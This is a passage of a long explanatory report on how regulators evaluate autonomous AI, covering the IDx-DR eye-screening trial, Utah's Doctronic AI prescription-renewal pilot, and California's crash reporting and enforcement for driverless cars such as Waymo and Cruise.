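| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |

The specificity result is convincing, since the whole interval lies above the target. For sensitivity, the best estimate is above the target, but the true figure could be a few points below it. The trial also set lower limits that the results had to exceed by a statistically significant margin, and they did. Another 40 participants had no complete reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still high enough to pass those lower limits.

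Most of the 25 misses were probably not urgent. The software caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, and all 16 with the most advanced form. The next yearly screening could catch a missed moderate case, if the person attends.

The targets were fixed percentages, so the trial did not compare the software with eye doctors on the same patients. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. These studies involved different patients, so they are only a rough guide to how the software compares with ophthalmologists.

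The share of patients who get tested may matter more than the accuracy of the test. If half of all patients see an ophthalmologist who catches 73% of cases, about 37% of all cases are found. Software with a sensitivity of 87% would find about 70% if testing at the ordinary doctor's office reached 80% of patients. The gain would be smaller if many of the patients it referred never went to the specialist.

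An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the trial's better reference images, less experienced photographers and less selected patients. A company that had relied on the laboratory figure would have expected 3 misses per 100 cases, rather than the roughly 13 implied by the trial.

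### Photographs the software could not read

The software gave no diagnosis for 33 of the 852 people with a complete reference grading, because their photographs were not good enough. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease. What happens to such patients depends on the clinic, and it changes the results:

- If the clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, the combined process finds 183 of 208 cases (88%), and its specificity is 86%.
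- If the clinic sends them home, it finds 173 of 208 cases (83%).

A trial that leaves out unreadable images therefore doesn't fully measure what will happen to patients. It can also conceal differences between groups. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on sensitivity or specificity, but 198 cases are too few to rule out moderate differences. Black participants made up 28% of the people with full results and 47% of the 73 without them. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference here, but a simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.001. Some of the 73 lacked a reference grading rather than a readable photograph, so the software may not be the cause. Even so, a clinic should check whether unreadable photographs are more common in some groups of its patients than in others.

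Getting usable photographs also took some work. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 24% needed eye drops to widen their pupils.

IDx-DR also detects only one disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. Patients who stop seeing a specialist every year because the software found nothing could therefore miss out on a diagnosis the specialist might have made. Those who would otherwise have had no eye examination are no worse off.

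### Wider use

The authorisation created a new category of device, which, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, covers prescription software that evaluates eye images to screen for retinal disease. Other products have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Many of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

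The maker of IDx-DR has developed a successor for a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study of the new system at eight primary care sites. The company paid for the study, and the FDA advised on its design. A new trial was sensible because the original results came from a different camera and so a different operating domain.

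England's national eye-screening programme makes much larger tests possible. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites an evaluation by Heydon and colleagues of another system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes. EyeArt caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral. Consecutive episodes are better evidence than a hand-picked collection, but this sensitivity figure doesn't mean that EyeArt is more accurate than IDx-DR, since sensitivity also depends on the reference standard and on how many healthy people the system refers.

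The same paper notes that autonomous systems can screen more people but lose the continual feedback that a human reader would provide. If the software misses a case, the clinic may not find out until a later examination, or until the patient's sight gets worse.

The maker of IDx-DR has a financial reason to look for such errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the company accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, which is unusual, and that more than 1,000 clinics use the system.

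### Approving updates in advance

The 2018 trial tested one fixed version of IDx-DR. *K213037*, Innolitics' record of a later FDA decision, shows that the agency cleared version 2.3 in June 2022 using data from the same trial. The new version had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. The test becomes less informative each time a company reuses the same images, because developers who keep choosing the version that does best on those 198 cases may end up with software that suits them particularly well.

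A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve future changes along with the device itself. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022. The maker submits three things:

1. A description of the specific changes it expects to make, such as adding a new camera or retraining on more images.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve.
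3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. If an update fails its tests, the maker can't release it under the plan. A change to the software's purpose, such as detecting glaucoma as well, would normally need a separate review.

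Suppose a plan for an eye-screening program allows the maker to release a version retrained for a new camera if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 82%. The maker tests the new version on 500 new patients with the disease, and it detects 435, or 87%. The interval runs from about 84% to 90%, so the update passes. If the next version detects only 420 (84%), the interval starts at about 81%, and the maker has to keep the old version.

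A fixed floor like this prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each version only has to perform about as well as the previous one. But the tests in such a plan apply when the maker changes the software, so they may not reveal that an unchanged version is doing worse because the patients or cameras have changed. Detecting that requires monitoring the software in use.

Such a plan could also suit software like Epic's sepsis model, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had done so, and they needed widely different thresholds. A plan could allow this retraining if each hospital's version passes a test on that hospital's patients before staff see its alerts.

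## Prescription renewals in Utah: promotion by number of patients

In October 2025 Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, signed an agreement with Utah that lets its AI renew prescriptions for 192 common drugs, eventually without a physician's prior approval. The agreement has no accuracy target, whereas IDx-DR had to reach accuracy targets in a trial before it could diagnose patients alone.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot on 6 January, calling it the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. The state signed the agreement through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax state rules so a company can test a product, and through the division that licenses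 doctors.

The system works as a classifier that sorts requests into those it can renew and those a physician should see. A miss is an unsafe renewal, and a false alarm is a safe request that it sends to a physician. In its proposal, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But planning treatment for an urgent-care visit is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

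### One renewal

Suppose a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out what happens next:

1. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name is hers.
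2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a database of patients' prescription histories. If it finds one with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about her other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a physician.
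5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must send a case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case falls outside the guidelines or the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point and must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

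### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement gives the AI more authority in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the AI, how many requests the AI approves, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician. The agreement lists these measures as benchmarks but sets no threshold for any of them. The only numerical requirement for moving to phase two is the patient count, though the office must also approve the move.

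Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would mean reviewing about 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases rather than all of them.

The state has since changed the first gate. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in it.

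### What the patient counts can show

By the rule of three, if none of the first 250 patients comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without harm, the upper bound is 0.24%, or 240 patients per 100,000.

Even these bounds are too favorable to the AI, because a physician can stop a bad renewal in phase one, so a clean record reflects the work of both. Harm may also appear only after the review ends, for example if a patient's kidneys slowly get worse on a drug they should have stopped taking.

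The original count also combined all the drugs. If the 1,250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, each drug would have six or seven, and seven patients without harm are consistent with a harm rate as high as 35%. Vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban are both on the list, and safe renewals of one are weak evidence that renewing the other is safe.

The amendment deals with much of this problem. The original list divides the drugs into nine classes, one of which is apixaban and four other anti-clotting drugs. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will check at least 250 prescriptions for anti-clotting drugs before any such prescription can skip prior review. But those 250 prescriptions may be for far fewer than 250 people. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

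### The first results

Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. The sample was small, but scaled to 1,000 requests the percentages look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI sent the case to a physician, who found this justified | 193 |
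| AI sent the case to a physician, who found this overcautious | 87 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. Physicians judged 69% of the other referrals justified.

The 91% figure is the more informative of the two. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If two physicians had reviewed every recommendation, the share approved by both would have been at most 91%.

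Some disagreement is normal, though. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians who disagreed with the AI did so because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk in these cases as minor to moderate at most. By then neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

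Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, says the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would reduce the false alarms but could let through more unsafe renewals. The results so far would then come from a version no longer in use, but the agreement does not require the patient count to restart after such a change.

### What agreement leaves out

The physicians in these results worked for Doctronic and judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient taking metformin for diabetes had developed kidney disease and didn't mention it, the AI could recommend renewal, the physician could see nothing wrong, and the case would count as agreement. Agreement therefore measures how well the AI reasons from the answers it collects and can't reveal a danger missing from them. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board,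 made the same point at a board meeting, according to minutes the State of Utah published.

The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a patient's full medical record may contain but Surescripts does not, including blood tests, new diagnoses, pregnancies and hospital discharge notes. It argues that the pilot needs these records less because its drug list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept because the list includes metformin and statins, which the memo itself uses as examples of why blood tests matter. The memo also proposes requiring recent blood tests for patients who take certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone.

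The office makes a better argument when it compares the AI with ordinary renewals. Clinicians covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little review, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and other medicines could be more careful than that. Delays can also do harm. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. But the memo concedes that a full record is most useful for long-term illness, which is the pilot's main focus. And nobody has yet compared the AI with ordinary renewals on similar patients. A fairly cheap first step would be for independent physicians to recheck a random sample of the AI's renewals against the patients' full records.

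The office decided not to require access to patients' records, because about a fifth of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline both. The state has also removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

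### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. Without reassessment, patients might stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

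The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. This was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when a renewal can reach the patient before a physician has seen it.

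Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued in May that renewals often require individual clinical judgement and that the state should not treat them as low-risk paperwork. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The state has since formed a working group with the board and begun an independent review of Doctronic's data. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and the office had said that any continuation would need a new decision.

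### Later pilots have numerical targets

Utah has approved several more pilots. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. Nolla Health's AI can also write first prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported on 8 October that two other newly approved pilots had not yet begun. In these, August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor therapy for women.

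| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each case first | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews cases afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Agreement required to advance | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

The figures for Legion come from a comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would miss both companies' targets, and even its 97% would miss Legion's. The comparison is rough, since the pilots may define agreement differently.

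A numerical target also leaves some uncertainty. Legion can pass its first phase with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of nearly 4%. And if the reviewers see only what the AI has collected, their agreement doesn't show whether that information is complete or correct. Doctronic's results have the same limitation. Nolla must also show that its AI missed none of the requests it has to refuse, such as those from pregnant patients. This is a more direct test of safety, provided that someone checks whether the patients' answers are true.

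The state is also drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a 24 November proposal that would classify clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for that patient before the patient received it. Doctronic's second phase would have no meaningful review under that definition, even though a physician would eventually look at every renewal.

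### How the pilot can end

Either the office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The state's ordinary rules then apply again, so a licensed clinician must authorise renewals. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can ask for a plan to fix the problem. The agreement becomes void if the company has no adequate plan.

No error rate triggers any of this. Officials told the board that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, but the agreement doesn't set values for those benchmarks. If physicians' agreement with the AI fell from 91% to 80%, the office would have to decide whether the drop was bad enough to act on.

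Nolla and Expect Fitness have a stricter rule. They must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the AI's authority to act alone stops while physicians go back to reviewing every case.

Either arrangement works only if someone notices the harm. Doctronic must report bad outcomes it learns of, but it does not alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The company updates the patient's Surescripts history, but telling the doctor is up to the patient.

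The monthly sample in phase three could also easily miss a problem. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians reviewed 5% of them, they would see 50. Even if 2% of renewals were unsafe, there would be a 36% chance that the month's sample contained none of the unsafe ones.

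## Driverless cars: why disengagements gave way to crash rates

Utah has judged Doctronic's AI largely by how often physicians agree with it. California long collected a similar figure for driverless cars, counting how often a human test driver took over from the software. The state dropped that measure in April 2026, and the best evidence on driverless cars now comes from crashes per mile.

A driverless car relies on many classifiers, such as those that tell a pedestrian from a lamp post or an open lane from a closed one. Outsiders can't score each of these classifications, so regulators and companies judge the car as a whole. During testing, the software is already the primary driver and the human test driver is the fallback. The next step is to remove the test driver.

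### What a disengagement counts

A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system switches off or the test driver takes over. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old legal definition, which covered technology failures and cases where safety required the driver to take control at once. Companies with testing permits had reported their disengagements every year since 2014, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Each company gave its test miles and described where and why each one happened, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports. The set released in February 2026 covered more than 9 million miles.

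The disengagement counts left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. They also left out cars with a deployment permit, which allows a company to carry paying passengers with no driver, so the public record of disengagements stopped when that service began.

The DMV warned that the disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies, but anyone could divide each company's miles by its disengagements and rank the results. Suppose firms A and B each test for 100,000 miles. In the city centre, A's car would crash twice in every 10,000 miles if nobody stepped in, and B's car four times. In the suburbs, the figures are 0.5 and 1. A's car would crash half as often as B's on either kind of road.

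| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in the city centre | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Miles in the suburbs | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 17 | 16 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 83 | 34 |
| Precautionary takeovers reported | 83 | 4 |
| Disengagements reported | 100 | 20 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Company A tests mostly in the city centre, so its drivers have to prevent about as many crashes as Company B's, even though A's car is better. A also tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, which adds 83 takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary. B's drivers wait longer, and B leaves most of their precautionary takeovers out of its report, arguing that safety did not require them. As a result, the reported figures make B's car look five times as good as A's.

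A firm could improve its disengagement rate without changing the software. It could test on easier roads, or tell its drivers to wait longer before taking control, which would make the tests more dangerous.

The count also gives every disengagement the same weight. In October 2021, the software in a Pony.ai test car shut itself down because of a tiny rounding error, and the car crashed into a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. The annual total counts that shutdown the same as a takeover by a driver who felt uneasy about a cyclist.

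The California DMV removed disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* that accompanied the new rules. Companies had asked for the change, partly to avoid the work of reporting routine events, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. Disengagements can still be useful inside a company, which can compare two versions of its software on the same routes with the same instructions to drivers. People using the public totals couldn't control for differences in routes or instructions.

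### What California requires instead

Under the rules of 28 April 2026, companies must report:

- **System failures:** each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilised vehicles:** each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking:** each time a car under test slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
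- **Collisions:** in the format the federal government uses, whatever permit the company holds.
- **Miles driven:** in testing and in commercial service.

Companies have the least discretion over data on hard braking, because the car's instruments record it. Hard braking also matters for safety, since a car that brakes for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind. According to a study cited by the California State Assembly, 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But a firm that tests on busy streets will still record more hard braking than one that tests in quiet suburbs.

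The definition of a system failure leaves more to the company's judgment. If a driver takes over because the car misjudged a pedestrian's path while all its equipment was working, the company may decide that this was not a malfunction. The new measure excludes most precautionary takeovers, but it may also exclude some of the mistakes that matter most.

The DMV used to learn about stuck cars from social media and the news. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and cars belonging to Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, stopped in the road. A company must now report how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of its cars stopped at once. The last point matters because the cars in a fleet share software and can all make the same mistake.

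The rules also require a company to test with a driver, and then without one, before it may apply to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each testing stage as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (over about 10,000 pounds, or 4.5 tonnes). Robotaxis therefore need at least 100,000 test miles before they can carry paying passengers, and heavy trucks need at least a million before they can go into service.

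### The safety case

Besides driving these miles, a company must describe its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Engineers in older industries such as nuclear power already write safety cases. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who prepared templates for autonomous systems, build a safety case from claims about the system, evidence that supports them, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers break it into smaller claims until each can be checked directly.

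Suppose a company claims that its car will not enter closed roadworks. It might split this into two claims, that the car recognises a closure and that it then finds another route. As evidence for the first, it could show that the car recognised 990 of 1,000 closures on a test track. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask engineers to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. If every closure on the track had a row of cones, but some real closures have only a sign at the top of the ramp, the 990 successes are weak evidence that the car will recognise real closures. The company would have to run new tests or keep its car off roads where closures may have no cones.

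A safety case can cover dangers that a car has never met on the road, which a count of miles can't do. But the company writes the case and may overlook an important reason to doubt it. The law firm Covington reports that a safety case in California must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV will assess its substance, with outside technical help if it wants. The DMV asks for a description of how the evidence supports the case but doesn't require all of the evidence. It may grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules don't define.

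### What 50,000 miles can show

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American average. That average was about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, with each mile as a trial, the fleet would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

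A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That distance is enough only if nobody is killed. If one death occurs, whoever is at fault, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles.

California's 50,000 miles are too few to provide useful evidence about deaths, since RAND's figure is about 5,500 times as large, and they provide little evidence about injuries. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of completing the distance without an injury crash, and a car with five times that crash rate would still have a 39% chance. In the first stage, a test driver is also there to prevent the crashes that would reveal a bad system.

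A large company can easily meet the minimum. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 61,000 a day.

A much higher minimum would expose the public to the same risk before release, though, because no company could drive 275 million miles without running something very like a commercial fleet. RAND concluded that developers and regulators needed other ways to demonstrate safety. The 50,000-mile minimum makes more sense as a check that the car basically works, with the safety case as the main evidence of safety before release and crash data used to test that case afterwards.

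### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo has published the largest set of such crash data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are the results that Waymo reports, per million miles:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
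| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row corresponds to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo counts a crash whether or not its car was at fault.

The comparator is harder to measure than the cars, since nobody records every crash that human drivers have. Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark in four steps:

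1. They take police-reported crashes and total miles for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the same types of road, leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both belong to the human population, but when a Waymo hits a human driver, only one vehicle belongs to Waymo's fleet. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the wrong figure would make human drivers look much safer.
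3. They raise the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, drivers do not report to the police.
4. They give each part of a city a weight according to how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes.

The cars' advantage varies with the kind of crash. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, it predicts 169 and Waymo had 88. The advantage is smaller there partly because better software can do less about a careless driver behind the car. Smart Cities Dive reports an independent finding that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers, but other drivers hit them from behind only 40% less often.

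### How far to trust the comparison

With about 180 injury crashes, chance could shift the 82% figure by only a few percentage points. The serious objections concern the benchmark and the kind of driving it covers.

One objection is that the adjustment for unreported crashes favors Waymo, since nobody knows the true number. Waymo concedes that the national estimate may not fit its cities. But even without any adjustment, the human crash rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

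Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars with poor safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change current road conditions, which include those drivers. That is reasonable if a robotaxi trip replaces one by an average driver, but the benefit may be smaller if it replaces one by a sober professional in a new car. Waymo says that no public data exist for a comparable benchmark of taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

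Waymo also has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, publishes the data for others to check, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has also done its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers counted only the crashes in the federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo reported.

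The two analyses agree much less about individual cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The IIHS study, which also includes crashes without injuries, found reductions of 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have a slightly higher injury-crash rate in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). Waymo's analysis still shows a larger reduction in San Francisco because its human benchmark there is 6.71, more than three times the one for Phoenix. The studies cover different crashes and different years, so both may be right. But the advantage in any one city depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human crash rate there, and it is less certain than the overall advantage.

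Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark comes from similar roads in the same places, so this restriction doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does limit the result to Waymo's operating domain. For example, the five cities get little snow, so the data provide almost no evidence about driving in it. The benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo began offering public rides in November 2025.

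Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, which gives about three crashes compared with an expected 58. Serious injuries serve as a surrogate for deaths, much as interval cancers did in the Swedish mammography trial.

For most other companies, nobody can make even this comparison. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, but could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo had published its driverless miles. It concluded that the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets grow much larger. California's new requirement to report miles should provide the missing mileage within the state.

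### How Waymo decides to release a version

The crash comparison describes software that has already been on the road, so it can't show whether a new version is ready. Waymo says the comparison does not establish what is "safe enough". Before a release, the company checks the proposed version against the approval guidelines in its safety framework. A safety case then describes the system, the methods and measures Waymo used to test it, and the results, along with an independent analysis of whether the approval process is sound. The standard for release is the absence of unreasonable risk.

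When Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions, it compares the software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. This answers part of the objection about drunk and distracted drivers, but only for the conflicts that Waymo chooses to test. The comparison can't provide a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state.

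After the release, crash data show whether the process worked. If Waymo approves several versions and they all have few crashes, its approval of the next one deserves more trust. Outsiders can check this record, whereas they have to take much of the release decision on trust. But the record is a better guide to familiar driving than to new conditions, and Waymo's worst trouble in 2026 came on freeways, which its published comparison leaves out.

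### Cruise: suspension after a crash

In August 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won approval to run a paid driverless service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit. It considered either step too drastic, so it reached an agreement with Cruise that the company would voluntarily halve its fleet.

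On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact and had tried to pull over, which is sensible after a minor collision but disastrous when a person is under the car.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented the crash. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise allegedly showed officials a video of the collision but paused it before the dragging. A regulator that relies on a company's account of an incident can't apply a reversal condition properly if the company leaves out the worst part.

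Cruise could still test with a driver in the car, but it never regained permission to drive without one in California. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Aurora: an observer in the driver's seat

Aurora began running trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked it to, as the vehicle contained some prototype parts. No crash or regulator's order had prompted the change.

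Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that the company did not think the observer was necessary for safety but had respected the request. The observer was not there to drive, and the software remained responsible for the whole trip, including pulling over if something went wrong. The reversal was therefore smaller than it looked from the roadside, where the truck again appeared to have a driver.

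The episode is weak evidence about whether Aurora's software is good or bad. It does show that a safety case for the software may not satisfy the company that built the brakes and steering, and that a supplier can force a step back even when the developer and the regulator are content.

### Waymo: off the freeways

About six months after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, its cars began driving past ramp-closure signs and into active work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026, then recalled about 4,000 cars to correct the software. It resumed freeway rides later that year.

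On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

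On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating without a driver on every freeway in the state. A spokesman cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into work zones and said that earlier restrictions and corrections had followed similar incidents in May, KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported. The order applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

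Waymo then paused its freeway rides elsewhere too, although the DMV has no authority outside California. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The pause makes sense if the cars share software, because a fault that leads cars into a closure in Burlingame could do the same in Phoenix.

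The DMV could act so precisely because the April rules let it limit a company's fleet size, area, hours or type of road, or require a person in the car, without suspending the whole permit. In 2023, it had needed Cruise's consent for a partial cut.

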